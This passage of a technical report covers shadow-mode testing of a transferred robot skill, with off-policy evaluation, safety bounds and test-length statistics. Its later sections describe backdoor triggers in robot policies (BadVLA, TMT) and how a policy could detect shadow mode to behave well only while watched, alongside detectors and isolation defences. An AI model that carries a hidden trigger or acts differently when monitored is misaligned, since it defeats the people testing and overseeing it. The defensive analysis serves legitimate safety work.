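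A likeness score can even rank a candidate that would collide above one that would not. Suppose a person operates the arm and steers it around a post, passing 50 mm to the left half the time and 50 mm to the right the other half. A candidate that always passes 50 mm to the left is either 0 mm or 100 mm from the operator's path, so its mean squared error is 5,000 mm². A candidate that heads straight for the post is always 50 mm away, so its mean squared error is only 2,500 mm². Engineers could instead compare each command with the nearest of several recorded solutions, but Arm B's script supplies only one solution for each bracket.

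### Why transfer makes the comparison harder

A transferred skill was learned on a different robot, so it will often disagree with the incumbent, sometimes for good reasons. Arm A can lower a bracket at full speed because its wrist sensor registers contact at once. Arm B has no such sensor, so its script slows down over the last 5 mm, and a candidate that doesn't slow down is wrong. In free air, though, the candidate's lower path may be better, because the script's waypoints may have been set for an older, longer gripper and keep the arm 40 mm higher than it now needs to be.

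The two controllers may also disagree because they use different inputs. Suppose the script's camera correction uses a bracket's position but not its angle. Since 94% of brackets arrive straight, the best command the script can give from position alone is to lower the bracket without rotating it. The candidate also uses the angle, so its best command for a turned bracket is to rotate it.

The script may also have information that the candidate lacks. For example, the script waits when a light barrier detects the operator's hand in the fixture. If the state mapping omits this signal, the candidate commands a descent, which would be correct if the fixture were clear. Engineers should compare the inputs each controller received before deciding which one is wrong.

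### Estimating value instead of likeness

Engineers can instead try to estimate how well the candidate would do. A policy's *value*, $V(\pi)$, is its expected score when it is in control. If a placed bracket scores 1 and any other result scores 0, the value is the success rate. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy from data that a different policy collected.

It is easiest to explain with an incumbent that varies its choices. Suppose the script approached from above on 800 of 1,000 brackets and from the side on 200, choosing at random. It placed 720 of the first group and 192 of the second, a success rate of 91.2%. The candidate would approach from above 30% of the time and from the side 70%. To estimate its value, engineers multiply each result by an *importance weight*, the candidate's probability of making that choice divided by the script's. The weights are $0.3/0.8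 = 0.375$ and $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$, so the estimate is

$$\frac{0.375 \times 720 + 3.5 \times 192}{1000} = 0.942.$$

When a run consists of many steps, its weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_I(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. Small differences multiply quickly. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the script to choose each logged action, the weight after 50 steps is $1.1^{50} \approx 117$. If the ratio is 0.9 at each step, the weight is about 0.005. One run of the first kind then counts as much as 23,000 of the second.

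Those are extremes, because ratios usually vary within a run. Over 50 steps, which take only two and a half seconds on arm B, 1,000 logged runs are worth about 610 runs by the candidate itself if each ratio is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9. If each is instead equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, about 70,000 logged runs are worth only one candidate run. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) describes the same trade-off for single decisions: weighting gives the right answer on average if the incumbent's probabilities are known, but the estimate becomes unreliable when the two policies differ substantially.

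### A script that never varies

Arm B's script always computes the same command from the same inputs, so its log contains no results for any other command. The candidate that copies the script on 940 brackets and correctly rotates the other 60 gets a weight of 1 for each of the 940 and 0 for each of the 60. Its estimated value is therefore 94% instead of the true 100%. A candidate that rotated the 60 the wrong way would also get 94%. If the candidate's commands differed from the script's by even a fraction of a millimetre a second, every weight would be zero.

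Some policies can't supply the probabilities either. In *ALOE*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a type of policy that produces actions by gradually transforming random noise. They can't calculate the exact probability of an action, so they use a substitute in training.

The company could vary the script, for example by having it choose at random between two approaches that engineers have already tested. The log would then support estimates for any rule that chooses between those two, but not for a third approach. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, weight starting situations instead of using action probabilities. Their system collects more of the situations in which a robot is likely to fail, then uses weights to correct the imbalance. A similar correction could help if a test contained too many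 turned brackets, but it wouldn't show what the candidate's commands would do to them.

### What a model adds and what it assumes

Engineers can estimate the missing results with a model $\hat\mu(s, a)$ that predicts the result of each action, then average its predictions over the candidate's choices. This estimate varies less than a weighted one, but it is wrong if the model is wrong. If the model predicts 80% success for both approaches, the candidate's estimated value is 80%.

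A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model and uses the weighted results to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi_C(a \mid s_i)\,\hat\mu(s_i,a) + \frac{\pi_C(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_I(a_i \mid s_i)}\big(r_i - \hat\mu(s_i,a_i)\big)\right],$$

where $r_i$ is the score of the $i$-th placement. With the randomly varying script, the model underpredicts successes by 80 from above and 32 from the side. The correction is $(0.375 \times 80 + 3.5 \times 32)/1000 = 0.142$, which brings the estimate back to 0.942. The estimator is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right.

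It still needs data on the actions the candidate would choose. If the script had approached from above all 1,000 times and succeeded 900 times, the correction would be only 0.03 and the estimate 0.83. The model's prediction for the side approach would remain uncorrected. *Physical AI* therefore concludes that off-policy evaluation can help select policies but can't validate behavior that the logged data don't support.

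Missing variables can also bias a model's predictions. Suppose the script places brackets slowly when the feeder signals that they are oily. Oily brackets jam more often. If the log doesn't include the feeder's signal, a model trained on it will attribute the jams to slow placement and undervalue a candidate that places brackets slowly.

For robots, the model is sometimes a video-generating world model. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that theirs preserved the relative ranking of policies but had difficulty generating realistic interaction with objects. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared predictions with 90 matched sessions on real robots, using GPT-5 to judge which generated videos showed success. The predicted ranking was nearly right, and the only reported discrepancy was a predicted tie between two policies whose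 real success counts differed by one. A correct ranking helps choose between versions of a candidate, but it doesn't show whether the best one beats the script.

### A safety test based on the lower bound

An estimate can also be too high by chance, so *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) bases the decision on a cautious lower limit.

1. Engineers divide the logged runs, with about a fifth for finding a candidate and the rest for testing it.
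2. They choose one candidate using only the first part.
3. On the second part, they multiply each run's score by its importance weight. From the results they calculate a lower bound, $\hat V_-(\pi_C)$, that exceeds the candidate's true value with a probability of at most $\delta$, such as 5%.
4. They promote the candidate only if the bound exceeds the incumbent's estimated value:

$$\hat V_-(\pi_C) > \hat V(\pi_I).$$

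With the 1,000 brackets from the randomly varying script, an ordinary 95% lower bound on the candidate's value is about 0.877. That is below the script's 0.912, so the company would keep the script even though the candidate is better. The bound would be expected to reach 0.912 after about 4,700 brackets, which is less than two days of production. With a doubly robust estimate and an accurate model, only about 310 brackets would be enough if the script's value were already known. These sample sizes are small because each placement involves a single choice between two approaches.

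Thomas and colleagues tried the test on a small grid world, online advertising and Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. On Mountain Car, the strictest version of the test could approve an improvement after 900 runs, or after 400 if the search stayed closer to the starting policy. A version that made more statistical assumptions needed as few as 50 runs. The test approved a worse policy less than 0.6% of the time on Mountain Car, and never in the other two tasks.

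*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also used Mountain Car and reported much larger gains with doubly robust estimates than with importance weighting alone, which could not be used to accept a policy too different from the incumbent. However, most of the candidates in that experiment were good, which favored doubly robust estimation because it allowed larger departures from the incumbent.

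Repeated testing weakens the guarantee. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's limit on the probability of at least one wrong approval in $k$ tests from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$. If the company tested ten versions at 5% each, the limit would be 50%. Testing each at 0.5% would bring it back to 5%.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) applies the bound to the difference between the two policies and requires that bound to be above zero, which also allows for uncertainty about the incumbent's value. But the incumbent may even then be a poor standard. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) argues that "a gain over an unsafe baseline alone is insufficient", and that engineers should assess a policy together with its observation processing, action interface, monitor and backup controller. For arm B, the company should set an absolute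 limit on contact force, regardless of the force the script uses.

### Value estimates in driving and on physical robots

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to a simulated driving program. A new version replaced the current one only if the lower bound on its value, at 90% confidence, exceeded the current version's estimated value. The final program's total reward was 44.7% higher than that of a standard learning program when a truck cut in suddenly, and 108.2% higher when the vehicle in front braked hard. The method used to train each new version discourages large changes in action probabilities, which helps keep the weights moderate. A skill learned on another robot has not been trained to stay close to the script in this way.

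Recent work on physical robots uses value estimates mainly to train policies, then tests the resulting policies in real trials. *Q-VGM* (2026) and *OVOGO* (2026) both start with a $\pi_{0.5}$ policy fine-tuned on a few demonstrations. The robot runs this policy 100 times on each task, and the policy then learns from recordings of those runs, with no further robot movement during training.

| Method | Task | Successes before | Successes after |
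|---|---|---|---|
| *Q-VGM* | Handing over a microphone | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| *Q-VGM* | Picking up a cup | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| *Q-VGM* | Lifting a pot | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| *OVOGO* | Stacking blocks | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the block-stacking test, two other training methods succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. With so few trials, a lead of three could be chance. The ALOE study ran 60 trials each of packing phones, folding laundry, sorting objects and assembling a phone, and its method had the highest success rate on all four tasks. Its training data had little coverage of many of the current policy's actions, so the method uses the lowest of several value estimates.

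These results show that value estimates can improve a policy. They give less support for using them to approve a silent candidate, because the policies being improved had already controlled the robot.

### Human review and task rules

People can judge mismatches without treating the script as correct. Engineers could draw both planned movements over the camera image, hide which controller produced them, and ask reviewers whether each is acceptable. Guan and colleagues describe a similar development in automated driving, where the WOD-E2E benchmark takes human raters' preferences into account. If 6% of arm B's 2,880 daily brackets produced a mismatch, reviewers would have about 173 cases a day, which would take nearly three hours at a minute each.

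A reviewer can easily see that a bracket needs turning, but it is much harder to judge whether the bracket would catch on the rim when the candidate slides it in, because the video shows only the script's placement.

Engineers can also score the candidate's commands against rules for the task. For arm B, the rules might require the gripper to stay clear of the fixture's walls, rotate a turned bracket before lowering it, and open only within 0.5 mm of centre. A candidate that handles turned brackets correctly would then score better than the script, and if both failed to rotate them, both would be marked down. But the rules can omit something that matters, and a sequence of permitted commands can still end in a jam.

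Rules about results have their own problems, even in a live trial. Pass or fail can be too coarse a measure, since, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) points out, a policy that completes 90% of a task has the same success rate, zero, as one that never moves. Time limits can also distort the score. If arm B's rule allowed five seconds per bracket, a candidate that detected a poor grip, put the bracket down and placed it correctly in seven seconds would count as a failure. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) note in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* that recordings don't distinguish a policy that has failed from one that ran out of time while recovering. Their method gives a timed-out attempt partial credit if it reached a state similar to one from which another attempt succeeded.

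## How much silent running is enough, and what it can miss

Whichever score the company uses, it has to decide how long the candidate must run silently before the result counts as evidence. The simplest case to calculate is a run without a single serious mismatch, meaning a placement in which the candidate breaks the limits in the promotion rule. If this happens in a share $p$ of placements, independently each time, the probability of $n$ placements without one is $(1-p)^n$. To exclude a rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, the run must be long enough that a candidate with that rate would get through it cleanly at most 5% of the time:

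$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, $n$ is 2,995, which arm B reaches early on its second day. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, $n$ is close to $3/p$ for any small rate $p$. Excluding a rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 placements, or 104 days of production. A rule that tolerates one serious mismatch needs a longer run, about 4,740 placements for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

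The clean run puts an upper bound only on the rate of serious mismatches on brackets that the script handles, not on how often the candidate would fail in control. A perfect copy of the script would pass but still jam on turned brackets, and small errors within the tolerance might grow once the candidate takes control.

A candidate that correctly rotates turned brackets will produce mismatches, so its run counts as clean only if engineers exclude the ones that reviewers approve. The bound then also depends on the reviewers' judgement.

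### Rare situations

Suppose two brackets arrive stuck together once in 10,000 placements. The chance that this happens at least once in a run of 3,000 is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{3000} \approx 0.26,$$

so the run will probably end without it. Seeing it once would hardly help, since one good response is compatible with a high failure rate. To exclude a failure rate of 10% in this one situation, engineers need 29 clean encounters, which would take about 290,000 placements, or 100 days.

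A station may also have many different situations that are each rare. If there are fifty, and each occurs in 1 of 10,000 placements, one of them comes up every 200 placements on average. A run of 3,000 placements would contain about 13 of the fifty and miss the other 37. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes this argument about cars. If dangerous situations are numerous and individually rare, developers may be unable to do enough testing to find them, even when the evidence about known hazards is all good.

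One remedy is to make rare events more frequent in testing and correct for it afterwards. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a traffic simulator in which other road users behave dangerously more often than in reality. They then used importance weights, as in off-policy evaluation, to convert the results to ordinary traffic. When they tested Autoware, an open-source driving program, they found a rate of about one crash per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found previously unknown faults, such as unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which the developers fixed.

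On arm B, engineers can place 29 stuck pairs in the feeder in one morning and let the script handle them while the candidate runs silently. They can do the same for any situation that comes from outside the robot, but only if somebody has thought of it. Ordinary running is still needed for the rest. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

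A longer run doesn't test states that only the candidate would produce. A competent incumbent avoids the states in which recovery matters most, such as holding a bracket 20 mm off centre just above the fixture. If the company replaced the script with a more reliable one, the silent test would contain even fewer of these states.

A controller that copes with a hard case may still fail an easier one, so engineers can't fill such gaps by assuming that it will cope. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight open driving programs and found that most could pass a hard case and fail an easier one. Programs that completed a manoeuvre from its starting point could also fail when started partway through. A candidate that handles brackets turned by 40° may therefore fail at 20°, and one that agrees with the script from the feeder onward may fail if it takes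 over halfway.

Li and colleagues also warn against tests that are too easy. If a car drives through a green light, nobody can tell whether it responded to the light or ignored it. Tests on arm B have the same problem because most of its brackets arrive straight, so a candidate that ignored the bracket's angle would match the script on nearly all of them.

### Placements that are not independent

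The calculation also assumes that each placement is independent of the others. Control steps can't be counted the same way, because successive steps share the same bracket and nearly the same image. If 30 brackets, or ten minutes of production, yield 3,000 clean control steps, those steps are closer to 30 independent cases than to 3,000.

Whole placements can depend on one another too. Brackets from one oily batch may all confuse the candidate, and evening glare may affect every placement for an hour. If brackets come in batches of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two placements in the same batch, a common correction for the effective number of cases is

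$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With batches of 120 and a correlation of only 0.05, a day's 2,880 placements provide about as much information as 414 independent ones. The company would need about 20,800 placements, or a little over seven days, to exclude a mismatch rate of 1 in 1,000. The formula describes the uncertainty of an average, so it is only a rough guide when there are no mismatches.

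A stricter method counts each batch of 120 placements as one case, which is clean only if every placement is clean. At 24 batches a day, 2,995 clean batches would take 125 days. If the batches are independent, they would show with 95% confidence that no more than 1 batch in 1,000 contains a serious mismatch. Few companies would wait that long, but they can at least include batches from several suppliers, different shifts and a maintenance day in the run.

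### Testing until something passes

Suppose engineers leave the log running and promote the candidate as soon as it makes 2,995 clean placements in a row. If its true mismatch rate is 1 in 1,000, any given stretch of that length has only a 5% chance of being clean. But a clean stretch will come eventually, after 19,000 placements on average, which takes less than a week. That stretch looks exactly like a successful test, so the engineers must report the whole log.

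To allow for retests, the company can divide the 5% risk among the attempts. Attempt number $k$ might have the share

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

These shares add up to no more than 5%, however many attempts there are. The first attempt needs 3,688 clean placements, the second 4,786 and the third 5,478, with none reused from an earlier attempt. The same limits apply if engineers alter the candidate between attempts. Unlike the earlier correction for ten planned tests, this one doesn't require anyone to decide the number of attempts in advance.

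Choosing the best of many candidates creates a similar problem. Suppose engineers test twenty versions, each with a true mismatch rate of 1 in 1,000, on separate sets of 2,995 placements. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean run, so the chance that at least one has a clean run is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, and that version will look best. Choosing the highest average score also inflates the result. If all twenty versions truly match the script 97% of the time and each measurement has a standard error of half a percentage point, the highest of the twenty scores will be about 97.9% on average.

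The company can correct for this in two ways. It can require a stricter result from every version, at a risk of 0.25% each, which requires 5,989 clean placements per version. Or it can choose the best version from one run and test only that version on 2,995 new placements. If the versions first run side by side for about 3,000 placements, the second method takes about as long as the first. It also remains valid if nobody recorded how many versions the engineers tried.

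### When to start again

A silent run is evidence about one version of the candidate at one station. UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. UL (2023), which publishes the standard, explains that this argument has to cover the initial vehicle and each software update. The same principle seems to apply to arm B.

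| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Any command | Replay of old logs, then the full silent run |
| State or action mapping | Any input or command | Mapping checks and replay, then the full silent run |
| Camera or its position | Every image | The full silent run, since old recordings contain the old view |
| Gripper fingers or other tool | The bracket's position in the grip, and the force on it | The silent run, then tests with movement |
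| Lighting, feeder, fixture or supplier | Which situations occur, and how often | The silent run at the changed station |
| The script | The states in the log and the standard of comparison | The silent run beside the new script |

Some updates, such as a new version of a software library, shouldn't change any command. Engineers can check this by replaying 100,000 logged placements through the old and new versions. If all commands are identical, they can rule out differences on more than about 1 in 33,000 placements, provided future brackets resemble the logged ones. They still need a short live run to check the timing.

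The company also needs to know exactly which version it tested. *Nautilus* (Jin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes research software that records the exact version of the code and its software environment for each experiment. The software also compares observation and action formats before launch, to catch a policy with seven outputs before anyone connects it to a six-jointed arm. The company should record the weights, mappings, camera calibration and script version in the same way.

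### A skill with a hidden trigger

The calculations so far assume that faults appear by chance, but someone can also train one into a policy deliberately. Such a fault, called a *backdoor*, appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and the policy otherwise works normally.

Researchers have demonstrated backdoors in *vision-language-action* models, which compute robot actions from images and a written instruction. *BadVLA* (2025) reports that a tampered policy still succeeded in 96.7% of runs on one set of simulated tasks when the trigger was absent. With the same trigger present, the attack worked in more than 93% of runs on every set of tasks. *TMT* (2026) examines three such attacks, which make the robot fail at its task, pursue a different goal, or open its gripper. With the trigger present, the robots completed their original tasks in at most 0.4% of runs.

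A clean silent run offers almost no protection against an attack that depends on a trigger. The bound of 2,995 placements applies to future brackets only if they come from the same mixture as the tested ones. An attacker can keep the trigger out of the station during the test and bring it in later, so even a year-long silent run would not reveal the attack. If the trigger did appear during the run, the log might contain a sudden command to open the gripper in mid-air, which engineers would notice. A command to move toward the wrong object would be easier to mistake for ordinary disagreement.

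Defences that examine a policy's internal calculations are more promising. The detector in *TMT* learns from harmless runs of the policy, without information about the trigger. One part learns what the network's inputs normally look like after their first processing, and another learns how they normally change from one layer to the next. If either departs too far from normal, the detector raises an alarm. On simulated tasks that it hadn't trained on, it detected 100%, 83% and 74% of triggered runs for the three attacks, and raised false alarms in 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% of harmless runs. A rate of 8.6% would mean nearly 250 false alarms a day on arm B.

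On a real arm, the detector found every triggered run on two new tasks and raised no false alarms. But the test included at most 60 harmless runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. On new tasks, the detector also relies mainly on monitoring one layer transition, which the system selects only after it has confirmed an attack on a familiar task. A company that has never encountered the trigger would have no confirmed attack to use for that selection.

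Other methods try to remove the backdoor's effect. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) locates parts of the image that attract abnormal attention inside the network, then reconstructs the image without them before the policy acts. It reports that this restored safe behavior on real robots without retraining. The purification method in *TMT* retrains a copy of the policy to respond to triggered images as the original responds to clean ones. Success with the trigger present rose to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and success without it changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. But this retraining used pairs of clean and triggered observations, so it is most useful to someone who already has the trigger.

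### Can a policy tell that it is not in control?

A tampered policy might not need an object as its trigger. It could behave well during a silent test and differently once in control, if it could distinguish the two. In principle, the information is available. If the policy's input includes the last action that the arm carried out, it can compare that action with its own last command:

$$r_t = \lVert a_{t-1} - a^C_{t-1} \rVert.$$

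When the policy is in control, $r_t$ is zero unless a safety layer has altered the command. In shadow mode, $r_t$ is above zero whenever the script and the candidate disagreed one step earlier. The policy can detect this difference only if it has a record of its own commands or past observations from which it can recompute them. Removing the last action from the input would not fully hide the difference, because successive images would still show, for example, the gripper moving 4 mm left after the policy had commanded it to move right.

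The triggers in *BadVLA* and *TMT* were objects, marks in the image or words in the instruction, so these attacks don't show whether a robot policy uses the mismatch to tell when it isn't in control.

A policy could also respond to the mismatch without anyone intending it. Engineers can look for either kind of response by giving the candidate the same logged images with two histories of previous actions, one containing the script's actions and the other the candidate's own commands. If the candidate's next command differs greatly between the two, its behavior in shadow mode is a poor guide to its behavior when it controls the robot. A small difference on the tested images wouldn't rule out a rare trigger that combines the mismatch with something else.

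### The origin of a skill and what it can reach

Since testing can't exclude a backdoor, the company needs to know who made the skill and what data it was trained on. Jena and colleagues report that no accepted standard exists for signing a robot skill, attesting to its origin or auditing it. They propose measuring the share of available skills that come with a verifiable origin, a statement about training data and a reproducible test record.

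A digital signature would show that nobody had changed the file since the seller signed it, but not that the seller's training data were clean. If the company trained the placing skill itself but started from a downloaded general model, it would need the same information about that model. Using a detector like the one in *TMT* would also require access to the network's internal values, but Jena and colleagues describe the skills now on sale as sealed packages.

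Vendors promise to scan and test every skill. Jena and colleagues object that, for skills written as programs, no general procedure can verify safety in every case, because a skill's effect depends on the scene the robot encounters. They suggest that sellers declare the conditions a skill needs, and that a separate monitor limit what the skill does on unfamiliar inputs.

In the meantime, the company should treat the silent candidate as software that might try to move the robot. Jin and colleagues' research system runs a policy in its own *container*, an isolated software environment, and the policy only returns actions. A separate robot interface carries them out and can stop the robot. This separation is convenient for experiments but doesn't by itself make a shadow run safe, because the interface is designed to pass actions to the robot. For a silent run, engineers should leave out that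 interface and physically cut the path to the motor drives.

The candidate could also affect arm B without sending any motor command. It could spoil the script's images if it can change the camera's exposure, or alter the waypoints or the log if it can write to the script's computer. The candidate's computer should therefore receive a copy of the sensor data over a one-way connection, hold no passwords for other machines and have no internet access. A separate computer should record its outputs. Engineers should retest these restrictions after every update, which may bring new drivers or network settings.

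### What the vehicle standards require

Two standards for road vehicles address how much evidence a developer needs. One of them, ISO 21448, covers dangerous behavior that arises without a hardware or software fault, for example because a program misreads a scene. It defines an *acceptance criterion*, such as a tolerable accident rate, and a *validation target*, a test result that supports the claim that the criterion is met (ISO, 2022). A target could be an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behavior, and the calculation at the start of this section is one way to set that number. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) derives a validation target for field tests from the standard's activities.

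The standard's introduction, scope and definitions don't mention silent testing. They define hazards in terms of what the whole vehicle does, and a silent program doesn't affect what the vehicle does. On a plain reading, then, a thousand clean hours in shadow mode would not count as the endurance run in the example. Those hours could still help meet another requirement. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes the standard as requiring developers to show "with sufficient confidence" that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. Running a silent program on many cars could reveal some of those scenarios. Before release, developers must also define how they will monitor the system in use.

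UL 4600 leaves more for the developer to justify. According to UL, it sets no fixed number of test miles, but the safety case has to show that analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and safe public-road tests are together robust enough. A developer could include shadow-mode results in the safety case but would have to argue that they are relevant. Neither standard fully addresses backdoors. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, UL 4600 requires security but does not cover its details.

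Both standards concern vehicles, so neither sets requirements for arm B. The company would have to check what evidence is acceptable under the safety standards for industrial robots, and a carmaker would have to do the same for the UN and EU rules on automated driving.
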